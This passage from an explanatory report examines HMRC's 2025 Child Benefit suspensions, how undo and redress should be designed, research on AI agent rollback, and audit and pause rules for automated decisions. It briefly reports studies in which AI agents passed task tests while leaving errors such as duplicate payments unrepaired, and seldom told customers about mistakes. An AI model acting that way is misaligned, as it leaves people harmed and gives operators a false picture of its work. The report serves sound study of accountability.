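It also wrote a longer form for anyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), because the Brexit withdrawal agreement lets some people who move there keep the benefit. The new form had 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with seven pages and 18 questions for other destinations. HMRC couldn't say how many people received the long form but believes most did. The Home Office also accidentally searched five years of travel records instead of the pilot's 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started.

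In its equality assessment, HMRC considered the effect on eligible people. It predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for less than 1 per cent of recipients, and judged this better than asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility periodically. That judgement has some force if only time matters. Even if reconfirming took one minute, 6.9 million families would spend 115,000 hours on it, or about eight hours for each eligible person whom HMRC suspended. But a request to reconfirm wouldn't have immediately stopped anyone's payments, and HMRC described the harm as paperwork even though it knew it would also suspend payments.

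In a separate data protection assessment, officials considered the risk of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable", and the severity of the harm "minimal", according to *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* by The Detail, an investigative news site in Northern Ireland.

The people who lost their payments included a woman who missed her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and another who was in intensive care with sepsis when she was due to fly to Portugal, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Dublin and across the land border, which left no record of their return. HMRC asked claimants for bank statements, a letter from the child's school, a summary from their doctor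 and return tickets, which people who had never travelled did not have.

### How many suspensions were mistaken

By April 2026, HMRC had decided nearly all the cases.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the employment check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Undecided | 628 | 3% |

The first two rows add up to 14,156 people, or 59 per cent. In a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, updated the totals to about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with 100 cases still open. Marks (2026) counted some people who had asked HMRC to reconsider as ineligible, so his April figure of 9,500 was higher than the auditors' 9,010.

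Many news reports give a larger number of mistakes. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people, or 71 per cent, as eligible and had found only about 5 per cent ineligible (*Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). In March he reduced the number confirmed as eligible to 13,700. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of his letter, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC had mistakenly included cases that staff had screened but never opened as enquiries.

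The two percentages changed for different reasons. The number of eligible people dropped because of corrections to the records, since new decisions could only have added to that total. In Marks's revised table, the number confirmed by the end of December is 12,800. The ineligible share rose mainly because HMRC decided those cases last. It had found about 1,000 people ineligible by the end of December and 9,600 by the end of February.

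Most of those late findings were probably made because the families didn't reply. Marks told the committee in January that the people in the remaining cases hadn't responded to calls or letters, so HMRC deemed them to have left the country. That inference is often reasonable, since a family still in the UK would probably notice the missing money and respond. But some eligible people may have moved house or given up on the form. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals overturned around 14 per cent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. In the rollout, the number of people found ineligible fell by only about 300, or 3 per cent, between March and July.

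HMRC probably also accepted some people as eligible who were not. From late October, it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. The National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 14,400 may have been living abroad. The true share of mistaken suspensions could be somewhat above or below 60 per cent, but it was certainly high enough for the choice of gate to matter.

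### The two undo entries

HMRC acted fairly quickly once it recognised the problem. At the end of October it stopped opening new enquiries and trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the employment check. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It also apologised, gave people another four weeks to send evidence and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress.

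Under the procedure for setting tiers, the original design would have had these entries for a mistaken suspension:

| | HMRC | Eligible claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the undo | A caseworker, once evidence arrives | The claimant, after a letter or a missing payment |
| What it takes | Restarting the payment and adding the arrears | A form of up to 73 questions, four kinds of evidence and perhaps several calls |
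| How long it lasts | Probably minutes of work once the evidence is clear | About seven weeks on average, by a rough estimate |
| What stays lost | Staff time and some public trust | Hours of work, any fees or interest, and the strain of weeks without the money |

HMRC couldn't give the auditors an average time for restoring payments, because it opened and closed cases continuously and didn't record how long each one took. The average can still be estimated by subtracting the average suspension date from the average confirmation date. The average suspension date was about 5 October, based on the auditors' weekly counts. The average confirmation date was in late November, based on Marks's monthly totals and the auditors' finding that HMRC had settled about three quarters of eligible claims by mid-November.

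On average, eligible people waited about seven weeks between losing their payments and HMRC confirming their eligibility, assuming they lost their payments on roughly the same dates as everyone else. This doesn't include any further wait for the money to arrive. Some people waited much longer than average. On Marks's figures, about 1,600 people whom HMRC later accepted as eligible were still waiting for a decision at the end of December.

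The weekly rate for a first child was £26.05 in 2025–26, so a family with one child would have been missing about £180 after seven weeks. Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had backdated the payments "so that the customer is not worse off". That is true of the total benefit each family received, but it doesn't cover an overdraft charge in October or the hours spent collecting three months of bank statements, and nobody measured either. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It handled more than 22,500 calls from people in the rollout between August and February.

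The person's entry is clearly the worse of the two, so it should have set the tier. HMRC could still have suspended payments to suspected emigrants, but the suspension needed a gate, and HMRC had two obvious candidates.

### The employment check and a month's notice

Under the break-even rule, the employment check would have been the better choice. HMRC eventually cleared 5,327 of the 23,794 people this way, so it would have needed between four and five checks to prevent each mistaken suspension. If a check took fifteen minutes of staff time at £20 an hour, sparing one eligible family would have cost about £22. That family would have had no form to fill in and no interruption in payments, and might never have known that HMRC had looked at its file.

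The check can't clear people who are self-employed or live on benefits, and it can wrongly clear somebody who has moved abroad but stayed on a British payroll. Allowing for these wrong clearances would raise the cost by an unknown amount. Still, HMRC dropped the check because its temporary staff couldn't do it, then taught them a simpler version within weeks, and it could have waited until then to start.

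The check would have caught only 38 per cent of the mistakes, so the other 8,829 eligible people would have needed something else. HMRC could have sent the same letter but kept paying for a month while people replied. The main cost would have been another month of benefit for people who had no right to it:

9,010 people × £26.05 a week × 4⅓ weeks = about £1.02 million

This counts one child per claimant. Families on Child Benefit have 1.7 children on average, so adding £17.25 a week for each further child raises the cost to about £1.5 million. HMRC might have recovered some of that as overpayments, but nobody knows how much it could collect from people who had left the country.

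Both figures are small compared with the savings. HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 people it then counted as ineligible. That is more than four years of benefit at the first-child rate, so the estimate presumably includes payments that HMRC would otherwise have kept making for years. A month's notice would have cost around 2 per cent of the estimated savings.

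The notice could still have been a poor use of money, even at a small share of the savings, if it did little good. With the employment check already in place, the notice would have been worth £1.02 million if it had saved each of the 8,829 remaining people at least £115. If only half of them had replied in time to keep their payments, it would have had to save those people £230 each. Child Benefit goes both to households that get by comfortably, which might not lose that much from a seven-week delay in receiving £26 a week, and to households that have to borrow for food, which might lose far more.

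The notice also wouldn't have spared anyone the form. In Widlak and Peeters's terms, it would have reduced the burden of living with the error but not the burden of correcting it. But HMRC would probably have handled fewer anxious calls and restored fewer payments, though it hasn't yet published what that work cost. The case for the notice is good, but it depends on losses that HMRC never measured, which hardly matter to the case for the employment check.

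In the internal report that The Detail obtained, HMRC argued that stopping the money first protected public funds and had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". Suspension probably did prompt them, because people notice a missing payment sooner than they answer a letter. But HMRC could have written first and suspended only those who didn't reply. Everyone who answered would have kept their money, and the suspension would still have prompted the rest.

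### What human sign-off did not prevent

HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated decisions to open enquiries or to suspend or end payments. Staff followed guidance and could consider other circumstances. But moving the employment check had taken away the record most likely to show them that a suspension was wrong. A caseworker who saw a flight out and no flight back couldn't tell whether the family had emigrated or come home by ferry. HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the busiest week. Having more staff approve each decision on the same evidence would have changed very little.

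People had also approved the process itself. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the employment check and lengthen the form. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of these decisions. HMRC's customer service specialists didn't see the letters. A cross-government board had reviewed the pilot and recommended the wider rollout, but its job was to oversee data sharing, and HMRC didn't tell it about the changes.

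A gradual start can expose a problem like this only if the operator waits for the first results before expanding. HMRC started gradually but did not wait. It opened between about 200 and 430 enquiries a week until the middle of September, then 1,438 the next week and 2,520 the week after. Marks's table begins in October because HMRC started making decisions then. By that point it had opened almost 6,000 enquiries without knowing how any would turn out.

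HMRC also monitored figures that couldn't show the harm clearly. It tracked eligible and ineligible claims and the losses it had prevented, but had no targets for claimants' experience. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole didn't rise, but calls rose from 4 per cent of active enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13 per cent two weeks later. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, but it kept opening enquiries until the end of the month, and about 10,000 of the suspensions began in the week of 13 October or later. Automatically slowing new enquiries when calls from affected people rose would have prevented many of those suspensions.

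The pilot's results may have shown the problem in Northern Ireland. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people there during the rollout, and 744 of them, or 90 per cent, were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which might have been too few to reveal the problem. HMRC hasn't published the results of those cases. But if close to 90 per cent of them were eligible, anyone who separated the results by region would have seen the difference, because the eligible share for the whole pilot was below half.

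### The 2026 redesign

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with a different process.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout | 2026 redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment check | Before contact | After suspension | Before contact |
| When payments stop | With the first letter | With the first letter | After a month without a reply |
| First form | 5 pages, 14 questions | 14 pages and 73 questions, or 7 pages and 18 questions | 6 pages, 15 questions |
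| Travel records | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| New enquiries | 3,656 over about ten months | Up to 5,240 a week | 50 a week at first |

People who don't answer the first letter lose their payments but have another month to send evidence before HMRC makes a decision. HMRC no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors, and since April people have been able to send documents online. HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland whose trip was to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the recorded absence. During the first months a separate team checked every case, and staff followed up letters with calls and texts. HMRC now sends the long form only as a second step, to people who may qualify under the withdrawal agreement.

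The redesign therefore includes both gates and gives the notice to everyone who passes the employment check. Its weak point is the deadline. The Detail reports that one advice organisation told HMRC a month was tight because HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive. Another suggested asking people directly whether they had made the trip. The new form has a route for people who didn't travel as planned, but they still have to prove that they live in the UK.

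The early results are encouraging but limited. According to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650 of them. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39 per cent in the first rollout. But early closures are an unreliable guide, since only 8 per cent of the first-rollout cases closed by the end of November 2025 were ineligible. Marks did not say how many people had lost their payments after missing the first deadline, or how many of those turned out to be eligible, figures that would show whether the notice is working.

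HMRC raised the limit to 100 enquiries a week in April. HMRC must have raised it again later, because the published limits would have allowed fewer than 2,000 enquiries by late July. It has since made the exercise routine.

The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) invited evidence until 3 July for an inquiry into how government should manage the risks of new methods like this one. Earlier, after the auditors reported, the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, praised the pilot as innovative but called the first rollout "poorly managed" and "deeply distressing" for families whose benefit HMRC had wrongly suspended (Civil Service World, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*).

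The gentler process may save less money. Marks expects the five-year savings to fall below the £350 million the government estimated in 2024, and HMRC planned to publish new figures with the Autumn Budget of 2026. To make up some of the difference, HMRC wants to search a longer period of travel records, much as the Home Office did by accident in 2025. This time HMRC promises to exclude absences that ended before the benefit was awarded and to avoid investigating the same person twice. The National Audit Office has recommended that HMRC analyse how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups of claimants. If HMRC also separated the results by the age of the travel record, it could find out within a few hundred cases whether searching older records identifies emigrants or families who once took a long holiday.

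## Repairing the harm and testing whether the tiers work

HMRC backdated the payments it had wrongly stopped, but by April 2026 it had paid compensation to only 51 people, totalling £3,200. Even a well-chosen tier lets some mistakes through, so an operator has to plan how to repair them and how to find the affected people who never complain.

### What a full undo contains

The claimant's $400 monthly benefit stopped for 45 days because an agent confused her with another woman, so she went without $600. By the earlier estimate, she also spent nine hours, worth $135, getting it restored, and $80 on copies, travel, a late fee and loan interest.

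| Step | What the benefits office does | What she has still lost |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Marks her claim as active | $815 |
| Money | Pays the $600 in arrears | $215 |
| Fees and debts | Pays the $80 | $135 |
| Corrections | Tells everyone who received the wrong earnings figure | $135 |
| Compensation | Pays for the nine hours | Only what the estimate couldn't price, such as worry |

Neither marking the claim as active nor sending the corrections recovers any of the $815, but the corrections stop the loss from growing. If the housing department still has the other woman's wages on file, it may cut the claimant's rent support the following month. The agent therefore has to log every recipient when it sends data, because nobody will remember them all 45 days later.

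Some corrections need the affected person's permission. For example, a letter to her landlord explaining the late rent would reveal that she receives a benefit. Corrections also work only for false figures, because a recipient who has seen a true one will still know it.

If the office demands receipts for the $80, she may need another two hours, worth $30 at the same rate, to find them. A flat payment for each week of delay would overpay some people and underpay others, but it would reach everyone the office knew it had wronged. People with larger losses could still claim the difference.

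### Why a second action does not erase the first

A database transaction is a group of changes that the system makes either completely or not at all. A long transaction can block other work that needs the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones and letting other work run in between. The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the completed steps.

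The drawback of a saga is that others can see and act on each step as soon as it finishes. Suppose the agent suspends the claimant's benefit in one step and sends her a notice in the next. Between the two steps, the housing department reads her new status and ends her rent support. If the notice then fails to send, a compensating transaction restores her benefit but not her rent support, because the housing department's decision was not part of the saga.

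Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, warns that compensation may not return data to its original state. Restoring the old data can overwrite changes others have made since. Compensation can also fail partway, so the system has to record its progress and make each step safe to repeat. In the guide's example, a travel site books three flights for a customer but can't get the hotel. The site should offer another hotel and let the customer decide whether to cancel the flights. The bank customer deserves a similar choice, since someone facing a late rent payment may prefer that the bank pay the landlord today rather than issue a refund next month.

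In one case from Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments, an agent saved a change to a software project, and another contributor then saved newer work. The standard undo command removed the contributor's entry from the project's history and left the agent's in place. A guard that first checked for later changes blocked the command. Waghmare and Sufi recommend testing both that the mistake is gone and that legitimate later work survives.

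### Whose state agent rollback restores

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability among these agents, and says that even fewer can undo effects outside themselves. Some rollback systems repair only the agent. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces which of an agent's conclusions depended on a false memory and redoes them, but it can't undo irreversible effects outside the agent. This method would stop the benefits agent from confusing the two women again, but it wouldn't pay the claimant anything.

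Other systems also reverse changes that an agent has made to services. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies compensating transactions to plans carried out by several agents. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool saves what it would need to reverse its action before acting, and keeps a ready-made script for the reversal. The system delays external emails and payments, which can't be reversed, until agents with priority have finished. It deletes the saved material once the agent's session is committed. That suits minutes-long conflicts between agents, but a customer who discovers a freeze the next morning would be too late to have it reversed this way.

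*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's files and running programs and reverses its changes to supported remote services. It added only 1 to 3 per cent to completion times in system and database administration, so the slowdown is a poor reason for having no rollback. The paper also compares nine earlier systems by whether the user, the agent or the software that runs the agent can start a rollback. At the bank, the user is an employee, and the customer with the frozen account can't start one.

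*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users list facts the agent must not change. Its rollback screen flags effects that the system can't automatically repair. In a study with 37 participants, people felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more, even though the researchers kept the outcomes of its actions the same. Users' confidence in an undo button is therefore weak evidence that it repairs more harm.

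Agents are also poor at repairing mistakes by themselves. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restored 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error and had 12 models continue from there. The best model completed 16 per cent of recoveries unaided and 27 per cent with repair guidance. In one set of tasks involving personal apps, 84 runs passed the task's own test, but 40 of them left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place. An operator that judged its agent by completed tasks would count those 40 as successes.

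To recover completely in the telecom and banking tasks, a model also had to tell the simulated customer about the error. Without repair guidance, one model did this in 74 per cent of its runs, and no other model did it in more than 6 per cent. The operator should therefore notify the customer itself rather than rely on the agent to do it. Some errors could not be repaired. Wherever Dokme and colleagues could establish exactly when repair became impossible, it was at the mistaken action itself, so in those cases only a gate before the action could have helped.

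Repairs can go wrong too. In *UndoBench* (2026), when a service made a change but its confirmation was lost, agents that simply tried again duplicated the change in 53 per cent of trials. A unique label on each request prevents this, but only if the receiving service checks for it. If a benefits office paid the claimant's arrears twice, it would soon demand $600 back from her.

People also disagree about what a good repair is. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between plans for repairing harm an agent had done. Raters scored qualities including speed, thoroughness, side effects, communication and respect for the user's choices, and tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans. But two people rating the same pair agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement).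 The raters were judging invented incidents, and someone living with the damage might care more about thoroughness.

### Who has to start the repair

HMRC used its simplified employment check to restore thousands of payments without asking the affected families for anything, but other eligible people had to provide evidence. When people have to request a repair, it reaches only those who notice the mistake, work out whom to tell and keep pursuing it, so it favours people with time and confidence.

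When a complaint succeeds, the operator can look for other people harmed by the same error. If one claimant shows that the agent matched her by name alone, the operator can search for every suspension based on a name match. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends turning private benefits into collective ones wherever possible, so that one person's case spares others from bringing their own. Australia did the opposite with Robodebt, cancelling individual debts while it kept using the unlawful method.

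The operator knows what it owes in arrears but can't see every loss, such as a late fee the person was charged. It should restore the record and the money at once, then ask the person what other losses the mistake caused.

The largest body of evidence on repair by request comes from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older and disabled Americans receive public health insurance. These plans cover some treatments only if the insurer approves them in advance, which is called prior authorisation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

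That works out at about 380,000 overturned denials and 3.6 million that nobody appealed. Insurers wrongly denied about 3.3 million requests if the unappealed denials were as weak as the appealed ones, and at most 380,000 if every unappealed denial was right. The true number is probably in between, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the appeals data can't narrow the range. KFF also points out that some requests may have succeeded on appeal only because the original request was missing a document.

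KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025, the latest year with figures, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of standard requests and overturned 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. The 2024 figures covered all insurers and included urgent requests, so comparing the two years doesn't show that appeals became less successful. The new reports also don't have to include the number of appeals received, so an insurer that reports overturning 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

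If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Two other parts of the American system lack this step, and insurers there overturned 47 and 43 per cent of appealed denials. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the first appeal more carefully. The programmes differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but an automatic second review at least requires no extra effort from the patient.

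### Why appeals undercount mistakes

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 100 of them are mistaken. Ten people appeal and eight win. An operator that divides successful appeals by actions will report an error rate of 0.8 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. The 80 per cent success rate among appeals is also a poor estimate, because the ten people who appealed were unusually likely to have a case.

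The other 92 mistakes are among the 990 actions that nobody contested, and the operator has to audit a random sample of those actions to estimate how many mistakes they contain. If auditors examine 200 and find 19 mistakes, the rate among uncontested actions is probably between 6 and 14 per cent. The best estimate for all 1,000 actions is then 0.095 × 990 plus the 8 mistakes already found, or about 102.

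The auditor needs evidence that the agent didn't have, so someone has to call the customer. The caller should be brief and ask only for what the bank can't find elsewhere, or the audit will itself burden innocent people.

Some people won't answer, and the auditor mustn't count their cases as correct. If 40 of the 200 can't be reached and 16 of the remaining 160 cases are mistaken, the error rate in the sample could be from 8 to 28 per cent. Trying to reach those 40 people again would then be more useful than adding another 40 easy cases.

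### When claimants have agents too

AI agents may soon make appeals much easier and cheaper. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists ways agents could reduce each kind of administrative burden, including by explaining rules, gathering documents, tracking deadlines and making the follow-up calls that people dread. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* (2026), the consultant Tom Loosemore describes asking an agent whether his council tax band, which sets his local property tax, was fair. The agent reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and proposed next steps. He stopped it there, but reckons that a complete appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12p.

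Less burdensome appeals could help the claimant most by keeping her from giving up, because giving up accounted for most of the expected loss in the earlier estimate.

Institutions may struggle with the volume of requests. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 examples of government services receiving more requests, or more complex ones. Officials or reputable outside sources attributed each of these surges to AI. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025, and some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that claimants there became more likely to win. We can't tell from the 84 examples how much of the demand AI caused, and in almost all of them people used a language model to write text and handled the rest themselves.

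Governments responded to 14 of the surges by adding friction, such as access limits, and to 21 by introducing their own AI tools. Schmitz and colleagues still expect friction to tempt governments because it is the quickest response to deploy. It also deters poor and less digitally skilled people most. Loosemore warns of an arms race between governments and citizens that both would lose. Claimants without agents would lose first, because they would face obstacles designed for other people's software.

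Better defences take longer to build. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks, which let an office limit repeated requests from one person without charging everybody a fee. mySociety notes that the British Academy, which funds research, draws lots among applications above a quality threshold instead of demanding more paperwork. A lottery makes sense for scarce grants, but not for a benefit that every eligible person is entitled to.

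An operator could also misread a rise in appeals. Suppose agents increase the appeals in the earlier example from 10 to 200, and 60 succeed. The operator now corrects 60 of its 100 mistakes instead of eight, but it could take the new appeals for frivolous complaints because the success rate has fallen from 80 to 30 per cent.

### Measures for judging a tier

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a team can reset a test database but "a sent message stays sent". It suggests measuring the effects that remain after recovery and what they cost. Five measures cover most of this for the affected person.

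| Measure | How to calculate it | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to full restoration | Days from the action to the last step of the undo, for the median case and the slowest tenth | Starting the clock at the complaint; leaving out open cases |
| Hours of effort | Ask a sample of the people affected | Counting only time on the operator's phone line |
| Share of mistakes the operator found first | Mistakes found before anyone complained, divided by the estimated total | Dividing by known mistakes only |
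| Unrecovered loss | Estimated loss minus redress, on average and for the worst-affected tenth | Assuming that people who gave up lost nothing |
| Differences between groups | The other four measures and the error rate, by region, income, language or disability | Too few cases from small groups |

Leaving out open cases can make the first measure look much better than it should. Suppose a bank makes ten mistaken freezes. It lifts seven of them after 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days, and the other three are still in place after 60 days. The closed cases took 3.6 days on average. Across all ten, the median is 4.5 days, and the slowest tenth take more than 60. Published figures for Medicare Advantage insurers can also hide slow cases. Their median response time for a standard request was about one day in 2025, but they don't have to publish how long the slowest took.

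The share of mistakes that the operator found first depends just as heavily on whether undiscovered mistakes are included. If an operator finds 30 of 100 mistakes itself, learns of eight from appeals and never discovers the other 62, it has found 79 per cent of the known mistakes but only 30 per cent of the total.

Audits need to sample small groups at a higher rate. If 3 per cent of an agent's actions affect people in one region, a random audit of 200 will include about six of them, too few to reveal a problem unless it is very common. The operator can audit 50 cases from that region and give each less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

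### When to pause the agent or change the tier

An operator should write its pause rules before launch, when nobody has a backlog to clear or savings to defend. Suppose a bank audits 50 randomly chosen freezes each week and expects 5 per cent to be mistaken. It could pause the agent whenever it finds seven or more mistakes in an audit. If the rate stays at 5 per cent, chance alone will trigger a pause about once in 85 weeks. If a faulty update pushes the rate to 15 per cent, each weekly audit will have about a two-in-three chance of triggering one. A lower threshold would detect the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

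Weekly audits are too slow for a fault that freezes 2,000 accounts in a morning, so the bank also needs a daily limit on freezes. A single case of severe harm, such as a customer being unable to buy insulin, should be enough to stop similar actions until someone knows the cause.

Stopping the agent doesn't release the accounts it has already frozen. The bank has to recheck every freeze since the last good audit, starting with the customers who have the least money to fall back on. It also needs a way to carry on without the agent. If an agent pays emergency grants, trained staff must be ready to take over the payments, because pausing it would leave eligible people without food.

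Moving an action to a lighter tier needs more evidence than moving it to a stricter one. In the earlier example, an employee's check was worthwhile if more than about 2.4 per cent of freezes were mistaken. An audit that finds no mistakes in 50 freezes is not enough to justify dropping the check, because the true rate could still be almost 6 per cent. The bank would need about 125 freezes in a row without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 2.4 per cent.

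### Signs that a tier is failing

A manager who cites low complaints as proof of low harm is a warning sign, because complaints also fall when the form gets longer or the phone line gets slower. To tell whether the agent is making fewer mistakes or complaining has become harder, the operator can divide the number of complaints by the number of mistakes it estimates from audits. If complaints halve while the estimate stays at 100 mistakes, the agent hasn't improved and people are finding it harder to complain.

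Testing an undo only on the operator's own database doesn't show whether it repairs the harm to the customer. For a better test, the bank can freeze a volunteer's account without warning the fraud team, let the volunteer find out only when their card is declined, and time how long it takes until a rent payment goes through. This would expose problems that a database test cannot find, such as a phone menu with no option for frozen accounts.

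The easiest warning sign to check for is that restoration isn't timed, as in HMRC's first rollout. If an operator logs when each action takes effect and when the person has everything back, it can set a deadline for restoration and send overdue cases to an employee with the authority to release the money that day.
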